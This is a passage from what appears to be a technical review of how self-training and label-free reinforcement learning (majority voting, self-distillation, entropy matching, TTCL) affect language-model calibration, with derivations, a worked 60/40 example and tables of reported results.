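$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big]=\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

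The first step is to write out the average and the derivative of the logarithm. The probabilities then cancel, leaving the gradient of their sum. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

In the 60/40 model, training on answer A raises A's score relative to B's in proportion to 0.4, the probability A still lacks. Training on B lowers it in proportion to 0.6. A comes up 60% of the time, so its frequent small increases cancel B's rarer, larger decreases on average: 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) independently derived the same result in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, which describes plain self-training as a fixed point that gives the model nothing to learn.

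Sumit and colleagues identify two ways their standard loop upsets this balance. One is truncated sampling. With the common setting top-p = 0.95, the sampler chooses only among the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability. A token with a probability of 96% is therefore always chosen. Each fit pushes its probability up in proportion to the remaining 0.04, and the alternatives are never sampled, so they can't push it back down. The share of tokens chosen this way rose from 73% at the start to 90% after five rounds, so truncation becomes more severe as the model sharpens.

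Repeated passes over the same answers also raise confidence. During the second pass, the answers are no longer fresh samples from the model, because the first pass has already raised their probabilities. Suppose the 60/40 model is trained on one sampled answer per question until it has memorized them all. It would give A with certainty on 60% of the questions and B with certainty on the others. Its average probability for A would still be 60%, as the zero-gradient result implies, but it would be 100% confident in every answer and right only 52% of the time.

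To separate the two effects, they recorded the entropy of the model's generated answers in each round and calculated the fraction kept from one round to the next,

$$\kappa=\left(\frac{H_4}{H_0}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $H_g$ is the average entropy per token in round $g$. A value of 1 means no sharpening. In the standard loop, entropy fell from 0.293 to 0.117, which gives a $\kappa$ of 0.795.

| Entropy kept per round | Two passes | One pass |
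|---|---|---|
| Truncated sampling | 0.795 | 0.944 |
| Exact sampling | 0.856 | 1.003 |

The effects of exact sampling and single-pass training are almost perfectly additive. Exact sampling adds about 0.06 whether training makes one pass or two, and a single pass adds about 0.15 with either kind of sampling. Each exact-sampling figure comes from only one run, but the pattern fits the derivation well. Less training explains only part of the benefit of a single pass. When the researchers trained twice on half of the answers, keeping the number of steps the same, the model kept 0.881.

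Flat entropy did not mean steady calibration, however. The run with one pass and exact sampling, mentioned earlier, ended 7.3 points underconfident.

### Noise still accumulates

The derivation describes the average update, but individual updates are noisy. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, show that this noise can reduce entropy in the long run. Suppose an update is equally likely to move the 60/40 model to 70/30 or to 50/50. The average probability of A stays at 60%, but the average entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.652, because a step towards certainty reduces entropy more than an equal step away increases it. They prove that expected entropy falls whenever entropy is concave along the possible updates.

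They tested the idea by reversing the training signal, so that every sampled answer became less likely. The theorem predicts that entropy will still fall, through rare but sharp drops, even though common answers are penalized most often, which might be expected to spread the model's probabilities out. They report seeing such drops. Four rounds of flat entropy in one small run can't rule out a slow loss of this kind. The zero-gradient result rules out a steady push towards certainty, but it doesn't guarantee stability over hundreds of rounds.

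The samples also have to be independent. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that common software for running language models can break this condition without the user noticing. If a user sets one random seed for a whole batch, every request receives the same random numbers, and reusing the seed in the next round repeats them. Training makes the words those numbers favoured more likely, and in the next round the same numbers favour them again.

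In one 1.6-billion-parameter model, the share of four-word phrases that occurred only once fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds with a repeated seed, but ended at 0.95 with a new seed each round. All seven models that lost variety with the repeated seed kept it when each request had its own seed. Liu and Han measured variety in wording, not calibration, but their result suggests that a rapid collapse may come from the sampling software.

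Older experiments left the balanced regime in other ways. Herel and Mikolov (2024), in *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, had GPT-2 write a passage, train on it, and write another. One run ended in pure repetition after 133 updates, and higher learning rates and larger models sped up the collapse. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which alone sharpens the training target. At that temperature, the 60/40 model would produce A 62% of the time instead of 60%.

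Breaking the balance can also help. Zhang, Bai and colleagues did it deliberately to improve models' programming. They sampled one solution per problem using altered temperature and truncation settings, then fine-tuned the model on these unchecked solutions. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 42.4% to 55.3% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in five attempts rose more, from 53.5% to 71.6%, so it hadn't simply settled on one solution.

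Their explanation is that truncation removes unlikely tokens where only one continuation makes sense, while a higher temperature spreads probability more evenly where several do. Correct solutions don't seem to be essential for training. In a stress test at temperature 2.0 with no truncation, about 62% of the training samples contained no usable code, yet accuracy still reached 48.1%. They trained for a single round and did not measure calibration, so it is unknown whether confidence kept up with the gain in accuracy.

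### What the remedies change

Many remedies for model collapse target overconfidence, but their developers have usually judged them by accuracy or retained knowledge. In *ForTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) noticed that a fine-tuned model gives unusually high probabilities to text it wrote. Their truncated cross-entropy therefore ignores tokens the model already predicts with probability above a threshold, typically 0.9. They report that models trained this way tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing.

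Sumit and colleagues added this and several other remedies to their five-round loop. The drift column gives average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, at the starting model's temperature. Entropy matching, explained below, recalibrates without new labels.

| Training | Drift | AUROC | Accuracy of the surest fifth | ECE, old temperature | ECE, entropy matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
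| Standard loop | +4.9 | 0.704 | 80.0% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One pass | −1.7 | 0.727 | 84.4% | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Half the answers, two passes | −0.3 | 0.721 | 81.7% | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −1.9 | 0.714 | 83.1% | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.0 | 0.715 | 83.1% | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | −13.2 | 0.742 | 90.8% | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two exact samples per question | −6.9 | 0.742 | 88.3% | 0.112 | 0.089 |
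| Half reference answers | −19.0 | 0.720 | 88.1% | 0.192 | 0.074 |

Truncated cross-entropy, a single pass, and an entropy bonus that rewards spread-out token probabilities all kept confidence close to its calibrated starting level. None clearly improved the overall ranking, but a single pass preserved the top of it, with an average precision of 0.781, almost exactly the model's starting value. A single pass also takes less compute than the standard loop, so it is an easy first choice.

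The focal loss improved the ranking but left the model's confidence much too low. It multiplies each token's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. With $\gamma=2$, a token at 90% counts for 1% of its usual loss and one at 50% for a quarter, so the model learns mostly from tokens to which it assigns low probability. However, predicting the true probabilities no longer minimizes the loss. If A is the training answer 60% of the time, the ordinary fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model gives A 60%, whereas this focal loss is lowest at about 54%.

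Training on two exact samples per question had a similar effect, with the same gain in AUROC and a smaller overshoot. When the two samples disagree, training on both keeps the model from becoming certain of either answer. In the one run with four samples per question, the model ended up 12.9 points underconfident.

Replacing half of each round's answers with the dataset's reference answers is a standard defence against collapse, although it requires labels. It lowered raw ECE by 0.072, a clear improvement, but raw ECE tends to fall whenever an overconfident model becomes less confident. When the model started out calibrated, this method had the worst result in the table, leaving confidence 19 points too low.

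Training on only the answers the model was most confident in worsened calibration. The model was 4.6 points overconfident after training on the more confident half of the answers, but 0.3 points underconfident after training on a random half. This comparison includes only one run with selection, but the direction is expected, since selection removes the hesitant answers that would have balanced the confident ones.

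The evidence for the gains in ranking is limited. The statistical tests compare three runs with three others, with no correction for multiple comparisons, and every run answered the same 600 questions. The focal loss improved AUROC by 0.038 over the standard loop but by only 0.022 over the half-data run, a difference that can't be distinguished from chance with three seeds. The focal loss may help partly because the model learns less from its own answers.

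### Recalibrating without new labels

Entropy matching corrects the level of confidence by assuming that the model should remain as uncertain as it was at the start. After each round $g$, Sumit and colleagues choose the temperature $T_g$ for which

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}H\!\left(\operatorname{softmax}\!\big(z_i^{(g)}/T_g\big)\right)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}H\!\left(\operatorname{softmax}\!\big(z_i^{(0)}/T_0\big)\right).$$

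Here $z_i^{(g)}$ are the model's scores for the options of question $i$ in round $g$, and $T_0$ is the temperature that calibrated the starting model. The method needs one labelled set at the beginning to fit $T_0$. After that, it needs only questions without answers.

After the temperature correction, ECE was within 0.010 of the value from a fresh fit on labels in every variant except label smoothing. The correction didn't change ECE for the standard loop because a new temperature could improve it very little. It helped most where a remedy had overcorrected. With the focal loss, it lowered ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, compared with 0.091 for a fit on labels, and AUROC after the correction was 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop. Focal loss with the correction therefore gave the best combination of ECE and AUROC. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on reference answers,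 the correction lowered ECE from 0.247 to 0.057.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different reference point, the pre-trained model. This model has had only its initial training on text, and it is often better calibrated than the chat model that developers make from it. The method therefore fits the chat model's temperature to match the pre-trained model's probabilities, using only the questions on which the two models choose the same answer. When they disagree, the pre-trained model's confidence concerns a different answer, and the fit can drive the temperature towards infinity.

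On MMLU, this cut the ECE of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly lower than the 0.098 from fitting on labels. *SupportCal* (2026) keeps the disagreements but gives them less weight when other pretrained models offer little support, and reports a lower average ECE in nearly all of its tests.

These results also help show when to recalibrate. In the loop that Sumit and colleagues ran, the temperature adjusts only the reported confidence and plays no part in training, so one correction after the last round works as well as a correction in every round. A correction made before the first round no longer fits the model after later training. Recalibrating midway matters only if something in the loop uses the confidence scores, such as a filter that selects training answers.

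Entropy matching holds the model to its old uncertainty, so if training raised accuracy from 57% to 67%, the model would end up roughly ten points underconfident. The problem couldn't appear in this loop because accuracy hardly changed. Self-training is supposed to raise accuracy, but nobody has tested entropy matching on a run where it did.

### Why the balance fails under majority voting

The zero-gradient result requires the training answers to appear as often as the model produces them. A vote changes those frequencies by discarding the answers that lose. If $w$ is the fraction of questions on which A becomes the pseudo-label, and $p$ is the model's probability of answering A, the average push on A's score is

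$$w(1-p)-(1-w)p=w-p.$$

The push toward an answer is $w - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model samples the answer and $w$ is the probability that the answer becomes the training target. If the target is a single unfiltered sample, $w$ equals $p$ and the push is zero. If the model splits 60/40 between two answers, a majority vote among eight rollouts raises $w$ for the more likely answer to 0.71, so the push is 0.11. With 64 rollouts, the push is 0.35.

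With two possible answers, $w$ equals $p$ only when the model is unanimous or split exactly in half, and the slightest imbalance moves it away from an even split. Sampling exactly and training once on each pseudo-label would remove two sources of sharpening, but not this one. In reinforcement learning on votes, the rewards cause the departure from balance, and the theorem by He and colleagues describes the result.

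The small drift in the five-round experiment therefore does not reliably predict what would happen over repeated rounds of LMSI or TTRL. LMSI is closer to that experiment than TTRL is, since it also fine-tunes on the model's own text, but its vote and its initial sampling temperature of 0.7 both favour answers the model is already likely to give.

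## Does choosing questions and votes more carefully help?

Choosing questions and votes more carefully has raised accuracy and can prevent the collapse onto a single answer, but there is little evidence that it improves calibration. In chemistry, Chen and Li found better calibration after training on supposedly unreliable questions than on reliable ones. Filtering out wrong votes can also add to overconfidence, because it removes the questions that would have lowered the model's confidence in its usual answer.

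### Reliable votes leave little to learn

If all eight rollouts agree, the pseudo-label is probably right, but the model learns nothing from a vote reward. If the rollouts disagree, the model has more to learn, but there is less reason to trust the vote. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, measured this trade-off on 29,434 mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B attempted each one eight times with long reasoning off, and on 9,218 of them no answer won more than six votes. On 28% of these harder problems, no answer won half of the votes. On the rest, the most common answer was right 69% of the time, so about half of the harder problems had a usable and correct pseudo-label.

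Over the full set, 9% of problems had no usable vote and 87% of the remaining votes were right. These figures imply that the vote was right about 93% of the time on the easier problems, where at least seven attempts agreed. That is much better, but a model that became unanimous on those problems without changing its majority answers would still give a wrong answer with complete confidence on about one in fourteen.

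Li and colleagues found that a strict voting threshold lowered accuracy in U-OPSD, which gives the teacher a majority solution. The trained model scored 58.59 when an answer needed 30% of the votes and 44.40 when it needed 90%. This is partly because, with eight rollouts, only a unanimous vote reaches 90%, which leaves U-OPSD no dissenting rollouts to correct. At 30%, three matching rollouts are enough, which can leave five to learn from. They did not measure calibration in this threshold sweep.

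### Voting on easier problems instead

STONE, the method in *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, moves the vote from the original problem to easier ones that the model can solve more consistently. One training problem asks for the sum of the fifth powers of three cosines, and only three of the model's eight attempts agreed. The model then wrote easier problems asking for the sum of the same cosines and the sum of their squares, which it could answer consistently (0 and 3/2).

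For each of the harder problems, the model writes three easier ones and attempts each eight times. STONE keeps an easier problem if at least six attempts agree, if agreement is higher than on the original, and if the answer differs from the most common answer to the original. It requires a different answer because an easier problem with the same answer is usually the original reworded, and its solution would pass the unreliable vote on to the teacher. The teacher receives up to two of these easier problems with worked solutions but without the final answers, while the student receives only the original problem. Training otherwise follows OPSD.

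Filtering by agreement still lets some errors through. When Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check the easier problems, it judged 78% of those kept to be well posed and correctly answered, compared with 27% of those rejected. Among the kept problems, the share was 81% when the original problem had a wrong vote and 76% when it had no usable vote, so quality hardly depended on how the original vote had failed.

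With long reasoning off, STONE raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems from 41.0% to 54.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 43.6% to 66.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model. U-OPSD reached 49.5% and 54.3%. With long reasoning on, STONE gained about three points at both sizes. As with U-OPSD, these scores come from the best checkpoint on each benchmark. On Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model, STONE gained only 2.5 and 2.7 points, slightly more than the gains with true solutions.

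Choosing the harder problems contributed little to these gains. When Chen and colleagues applied STONE to every training problem, the Qwen averages fell by less than a point in three of the four settings and rose by a point in the fourth. Selection mainly saved computing time, since it left less than a third of the problems to process. The teacher's context mattered far more. With long reasoning off and the same training recipe, replacing the easier problems in that context with a true solution to the original problem lowered the averages by 9.3 and 13.0 points.

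No calibration figures accompany these results, but there is some reason to expect less overconfidence from STONE's teacher context than from others. According to the optimism proposition of Zhang, Peng and colleagues, overconfidence comes from a teacher that succeeds more often than its student can. On a sample of the harder problems, the teacher solved 46.1% with no extra context, 47.0% with the easier problems in view, 80.2% with the model's own majority solution, and 91.0% with the true solution. By this measure, STONE's teacher, which sees the easier problems, has an advantage of only 0.9 points, compared with 44.9 for a teacher that sees the true solution.

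The trained model also expressed more doubt. The word "Wait" appeared in 35% of the 4-billion-parameter model's competition answers before training and 71% after STONE. Training on true solutions instead lowered the share to 30%. But among answers to the same problem, those with such words were no more accurate than those without them, so the words are of little use for deciding which answers to trust.

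### Choosing questions by their neurons

Chen and Li select questions for N-OPSD without using votes. They look inside the model at its neurons, small units that each add something to the model's internal state when active. First, the model answers every unlabelled question without examples. For each token $\hat y$ that it writes, neuron $i$ gets the score

$$S_i=k_i\,(w_i\cdot e_{\hat y}),$$

where $k_i$ is the neuron's activation, $w_i$ is the direction in which it moves the internal state, and $e_{\hat y}$ is the direction that makes the token $\hat y$ more likely. A high score means that the neuron promoted the token the model actually wrote. The method keeps the 5,000 highest-scoring neurons for each token and pools them over the whole answer into a set $N(x)$ for question $x$.

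N-OPSD uses the size of this set to select questions, training only on the fifth of them with the fewest active neurons. In all four science subjects, questions that activated more neurons were more often answered wrongly, which Chen and Li interpret as a sign of internal conflict. Answer length may be a simpler explanation for part of this pattern. The set pools neurons over all tokens, so a longer answer will usually activate more of them, and models tend to write longer answers to harder questions. Chen and Li leave the relation between neuron count and answer length to future work.

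The same sets determine the teacher's examples. The distance between two questions is

$$J(x,x')=1-\frac{|N(x)\cap N(x')|}{|N(x)\cup N(x')|}.$$

If two questions each activate four neurons and share three of them, the distance between the questions is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For each training question, the teacher receives the ten nearest questions from the same subject, with the model's own solutions.

The dilemma about easy questions applies here too. Between 92% and 99% of the untrained model's rollouts on the selected questions were right, and majority voting improved on single rollouts by at most 0.34 points. A vote reward would have provided almost no training signal, so any learning had to come from differences in token probabilities. Accuracy improved only in materials and physics, the two subjects where the teacher was noticeably more certain than the student and so pushed it towards greater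 certainty. With only four subjects, this pattern is suggestive at best.

The ablations do not support the selection rule. In chemistry, training on the fifth of questions with the fewest active neurons changed ECE from 0.173 to 0.171. Training on the fifth with the most, which should be the least reliable, lowered it to 0.133. Perhaps the teacher stays less certain on hard questions and the student learns some of that uncertainty. The result could also be chance, since Chen and Li found no significant difference in accuracy or calibration between the two fifths overall. They did not test a randomly chosen fifth.

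The choice of examples had mixed effects on accuracy, given here in per cent:

| Teacher's examples | Chemistry | Biology | Materials | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 72.11 | 73.98 | 71.12 | 80.20 |
| Random, same subject | 68.48 | 74.14 | 73.79 | 81.97 |
| Most similar neurons | 72.03 | 74.02 | 73.39 | 83.13 |

Random examples did slightly better in biology and materials. In chemistry, matching by neurons prevented a loss of 3.6 points but produced no gain. The proposed explanation is that chemistry questions differ more from one another, so choosing similar examples matters more. For a question about breaking down plastics, the method found ten examples about breaking down polymers. Physics doesn't fit this explanation. Matching by neurons beat random choice by 1.2 points in physics, even though the examples it chose for a question about the acceleration of a 15 kg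 object were about heat engines and a machine-learning framework.

Chen and Li don't report ECE for random examples, so the effect of example choice on calibration is unknown. They do report it for the choice of questions, which made calibration worse in chemistry and made no clear difference overall. We therefore cannot confidently attribute any of N-OPSD's small calibration advantage over TTRL to selection. The advantage more likely comes from N-OPSD's token-by-token targets and a teacher context that never contains an answer to the current question.

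### Abstaining and penalizing

A method can also keep every question and be stricter about which votes to reward. GRPO gives weak votes a large influence. When only two of eight rollouts agree and the rest scatter, each of the two gets an advantage of +1.73, more than four times what each agreeing rollout gets when seven agree. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SCRL (selective-complementary reinforcement learning), which rewards the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise, it labels no answer correct.

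SCRL also gives negative labels. An answer counts as wrong if it has less than 12.5% of the votes and its rollouts have above-average token entropy. The entropy condition is meant to protect rare answers that the model reached with some certainty, since a few of those may be right. With 32 rollouts per question, SCRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 26.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 16.8% for TTRL.

Abstaining alone was not enough. On the same problems, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 8.4% with the full method but only 1.2% without negative labels, below the untrained model's 1.9%. Abstaining also lowered the score on Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, where the smaller model scored 29.5% with SCRL and 31.6% with TTRL. Yan and colleagues blame the many equivalent ways of writing a formula or rounding a number, which split the votes for a correct answer so that no version passed the threshold.

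The results concern accuracy, not calibration. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025 lowered its chance of solving a problem from another competition set at least once in 16 attempts from 67.5% to 60.2% with SCRL and to 54.2% with TTRL. SCRL thus reduced variety less than TTRL did. SCRL's reward also includes a small bonus for low entropy, which pushes the model towards certainty even when the method abstains.

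*Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDA, which combines a U-OPSD-style teacher with a penalty on rollouts that lose the vote. With Qwen3-4B, CoDA averaged 54.6% accuracy on five competition sets, compared with 53.7% without the penalty and 52.7% for TTRL. Guo and colleagues call the penalty "calibration", by which they mean a constraint on token probabilities, not agreement between confidence and accuracy.

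The paper describes the penalty as keeping minority answers from becoming more likely than they were at the start, but the formula also pushes them below that level. If $\ell$ is the log-ratio of a token's current probability to its original one, the penalty is $\log(1+e^{\beta\ell})$ minus a constant, with $\beta=0.1$. Its slope never reaches zero. For a token that has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, the downward push is still 89% as strong as at the start. A penalty like this could remove the disagreement that makes a vote share informative.

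### Leaving the answer tokens alone

Collapse may depend on a small part of the text. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes until it answered "1" to almost every question. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of questions whose answer is 1. Ye and colleagues did not report ECE, but because nearly every vote was unanimous, the vote-share ECE must have been close to 0.98.

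They think this happens because the weights are shared, so raising the probability of "1" in the answer to one question also raises it for others. A drift penalty summed over every token is also small when only a few answer tokens change. Their outcome-masked update (OMU) therefore still rewards agreement but trains only on the formatting and the reasoning before the final answer, not on the answer tokens themselves.

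The full method, which also refines the votes by having the model compare pairs of solutions, averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B. Majority voting averaged 41.4%, and training on correct labels averaged 43.9%. Without OMU, the average fell by 1.1 points and the collapse returned. With partial masking, training stayed stable when answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, degraded slowly at half, and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

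OMU prevents one answer from spreading to every question, but it probably does not prevent ordinary sharpening. Yaldiz and colleagues found that the reasoning almost completely determines the answer that follows, and OMU still reinforces reasoning that leads to popular answers. Its softer reward, which equals each answer's vote share, makes little difference. In the restaurant example, with votes split 5, 2 and 1, the advantages are +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68. An ordinary majority vote would give the majority answer almost the same advantage, +0.77.

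### Checking the winning answer

*JURY-RL* uses a proof checker to bring in evidence from outside the model. It translates the question and the winning answer into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. If the proof succeeds, rollouts with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Running one check per question limits the computation needed.

A proof can fail even when the answer is correct. On the training questions, the checker accepted 88.0% of correct answers, and 84.5% of accepted answers were correct. Lean rarely errs, but the translation can misstate the question. When the proof fails, *JURY-RL* slightly penalizes the majority answer and rewards the more popular of the remaining answers. If the proof of $108 failed in the restaurant example, the two rollouts that wrongly answered $96 would each get an advantage of +1.20, and the five correct rollouts would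 each get about −0.03.

With this fallback, *JURY-RL* averaged 43.9% on Qwen2.5-7B over the same nine benchmarks, level with training on correct labels. Giving no reward after a failed proof averaged 43.2%, and still rewarding the majority answer averaged 34.2%, well below plain majority voting. The last result makes sense, because a majority answer is more likely to be wrong if its proof failed. *JURY-RL* also kept more distinct answers per question during training than majority voting did, which suggests less sharpening. However, Chen and colleagues focus on accuracy and variety and do not establish whether confidence matched accuracy.

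### Why a perfect filter can still cause overconfidence

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used true labels to exclude every wrong majority vote from training. Accuracy then stayed stable, whereas it deteriorated when the wrong votes remained. This is strong evidence that wrong votes drive the collapse in accuracy, but it does not establish whether they also drive the collapse in calibration.

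The 60/40 model, which can't tell the questions where A is right from the rest, shows why. Suppose we fine-tune it on votes from eight rollouts and it learns to reproduce the frequencies in its training data:

| Labels used for training | Questions kept | Labels right | Model then gives A | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every majority vote | 100% | 54% | 71% | 0.11 |
| Votes with at least 7 of 8 | 11% | 59% | 93% | 0.33 |
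| Only correct votes | 54% | 100% | 79% | 0.19 |
| Correct labels for every question | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0 |

The perfect filter in the third row leaves only correct labels but still raises ECE from 0.11 to 0.19. Because A usually wins the vote, the filter keeps most of the questions where A is right and discards most of those where B is right. As a result, A is right on 79% of the training questions but only 60% of all questions. A strict threshold is even worse because it keeps mainly the votes that A happened to win by a wide margin, and the margin is weak evidence of whether A is correct.

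Real models can partly tell easy questions from hard ones, so the damage should be smaller than in this example. Where they can't, the training data must include correctly labelled questions that the model gets wrong for it to learn how often its top answer is wrong.

Buying labels for such questions could supply what the filter removes. Wang and colleagues propose a method called CARE that spends a limited budget where the majority vote would mislead training most. They measure this by the distance between two sets of GRPO advantages for the same rollouts, $A$ from the true label and $\tilde A$ from the vote:

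$$s=\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2.$$

Computing $s$ for a question requires its label, so CARE must choose which labels to buy without knowing $s$. It trains two small classifiers that use the model's internal state, the lengths of its answers and the distribution of votes. The first estimates whether the vote is right, and CARE trains the model on the votes rated most likely to be right. The second estimates $s$ for the remaining questions. CARE buys labels for those with the highest estimates and drops the rest. With labels for 20% of the questions, CARE consistently beat TTRL and came much closer to the performance of training with all the labels.

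CARE spends its label budget on improving the model's performance and does not use calibration to choose what to label. If seven of eight rollouts share a wrong answer and one is right, $s$ is 5.66, the highest possible value for eight rollouts. If all eight agree on a wrong answer, $s$ is zero, because every advantage is zero under either label. The value of $s$ therefore gives CARE no basis for labeling a unanimous wrong answer, even though confidence is furthest from accuracy in that case. Fine-tuning on the correct answer could still teach the model something there.

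## Can a model learn calibrated confidence without labels?

A model can learn to state much more realistic confidence without labels if its training includes a target that reflects uncertainty. That target can be the share of its sampled answers that agree, or the model's own judgement of its answers. Both have substantially reduced calibration error in small models. But neither is checked against correct answers, so the model can remain highly confident in a wrong answer that it always gives or always endorses.

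Ordinary annotation-free training has no such target. Zhang and colleagues tested three small models that some of them had trained in an earlier project on about 14,000 mathematics problems, without using the answers. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in a response. Training on majority votes raised confidence in 14 of 15 comparisons (three models on five test sets). On easier problems, accuracy rose faster than confidence, so ECE fell, for example from 0.305 to 0.180 for Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH500. On AIME 2024, the same model's accuracy fell from 13.8% to 12.1% and its ECE rose from 0.773 to 0.822.

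### Two rewards for one rollout

In October 2026 they proposed test-time calibration learning (TTCL), which keeps the majority reward and adds another for confidence. Each rollout $i$ contains some reasoning, an answer $a_i$ and a stated confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1. If $q(a)$ is the vote share of answer $a$ and $\tilde a$ is the most common answer, the two rewards are

$$r_i^{\text{corr}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }a_i=\tilde a\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad r_i^{\text{cal}}=-\big(c_i-q(a_i)\big)^2.$$

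Suppose the model answers the restaurant question 32 times, the number of rollouts that TTCL uses:

| Answer | Rollouts | Correctness reward | Advantage for reasoning and answer | Confidence target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $108 | 20 | 1 | +0.375 | 0.625 |
| $96 | 8 | 0 | −0.625 | 0.25 |
| $90 | 4 | 0 | −0.625 | 0.125 |

Like DCPO, TTCL applies the correctness advantage only to the reasoning and answer tokens and the calibration advantage only to the confidence tokens. It subtracts the group's average from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which avoids the overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec traced to that division.

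Now suppose 30 of the 32 rollouts state 95% confidence. Of the other two, one answers $108 and states 60%, and one answers $96 and states 30%. The average calibration reward is −0.255. Stating 60% after $108 gets an advantage of +0.25, and stating 95% after the same answer gets +0.15. Both are positive because the rollouts with unpopular answers lower the average. But stating 60% has the larger advantage, so repeated updates shift probability towards it.

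If the targets came from the current votes, they would rise as training made the votes agree. TTCL therefore keeps a cache of vote shares for each question. It fills the cache with the untrained model's votes, takes both the majority answer and the confidence targets from it for a full pass through the questions, and then mixes in the new votes:

$$q_{\text{cache}}^{\text{new}}(a)=0.99\,q_{\text{cache}}^{\text{old}}(a)+0.01\,q(a).$$

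The cache changes very slowly because each update is so small. Training makes 10 or 40 passes, depending on the test set, and the original votes still carry 91% of the weight in the last of 10 passes and 68% in the last of 40. Even if the restaurant votes became unanimous in the first pass, the target for $108 would rise from 0.625 to only 0.66 with 10 passes or 0.75 with 40. The drawback is that an answer missing from the original 32 rollouts starts with a target of zero, even if it is right.

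A frozen target can keep the stated confidence calibrated while the vote share becomes useless. In the 60/40 example, the majority reward pushes A's vote share towards 100%, but the cached target for A stays near 60%, which is also how often A is right. The model would then correctly state 60% confidence in an answer that all its rollouts give. Zhang and colleagues measured only the stated confidence, so TTCL may well leave the vote share as overconfident as TTRL does.

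The evidence for the cache itself is thin. When Qwen3-4B was trained on AIME 2024 without it, the rollouts on four example questions converged on a wrong answer while stated confidence climbed towards 100%. This confirms that the feedback loop can happen, but the paper gives no average over the 30 problems, so the cache's effect on overall ECE is unknown.

### Vote share or yes-or-no label

The paper's most useful control trains confidence on the majority label instead of the vote share. This amounts to RLCR with votes in place of true labels. The confidence target for $108 becomes 1 instead of 0.625, and the target for $96 becomes 0 instead of 0.25. The Brier penalty still rewards the model for reporting its true estimate, but the estimate is now of the chance that its answer wins the vote. Once the model can tell which answer wins, it does best by reporting 100% confidence in that answer.

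These are the ECEs of stated confidence:

| Model | Test | Untrained | Majority label | Vote share (TTCL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AMC | 0.383 | 0.158 | 0.091 |
| | AIME 2024 | 0.739 | 0.595 | 0.065 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.859 | 0.836 | 0.155 |
| | HotpotQA | 0.831 | 0.853 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-8B | AMC | 0.338 | 0.249 | 0.168 |
| | AIME 2024 | 0.753 | 0.450 | 0.120 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.873 | 0.751 | 0.190 |
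| | HotpotQA | 0.822 | 0.847 | 0.330 |

The vote share does better than the majority label in every comparison, usually by a wide margin. However, the untrained column shows that the models were already overconfident, and training on the majority label mostly failed to correct this. It lowered ECE in six of the eight rows and raised it by about 0.02 in the other two. For the smaller model on Natural Questions (NQ), ECE fell by 0.023 and accuracy rose by 2.3 points, so the model's stated confidence probably hardly changed.

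The majority label did more harm to the ranking. It lowered the smaller model's AUROC on all four tests, with the largest drop on HotpotQA, from 0.703 to 0.554. The vote share raised AUROC in all eight comparisons.

Two of the TTCL figures for the smaller model are uncertain. On HotpotQA, the ECE is 0.367 in the paper's main results and 0.244 in the control. The mean confidence in the appendix, 0.349, fits the lower figure, since it is exactly 0.244 above the control's accuracy of 10.5%. On Natural Questions, the appendix gives a mean confidence of 0.420 with 10.6% accuracy. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between the two, 0.314, but the reported ECE is 0.155. The appendix entries for Natural Questions and TriviaQA are probably swapped, because the confidence listed for each fits the other's ECE. Even an ECE of 0.314 would be far below the majority label's 0.836.

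A separate ablation shows why TTCL needs both rewards. With only the correctness reward, accuracy held up but calibration was much worse. With only the calibration reward, ECE was low but accuracy clearly fell.

### Testing on the training questions

TTCL adapts to each test set's questions without seeing their answers, and is then tested on the same questions. The AIME sets have 30 problems each, AMC has 40, and the samples from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA have 200 each. On AIME, training generates 1,280 rollouts per problem, enough for the model to memorise a suitable confidence for each one. Zhang and colleagues don't report calibration on unseen questions from the same source.

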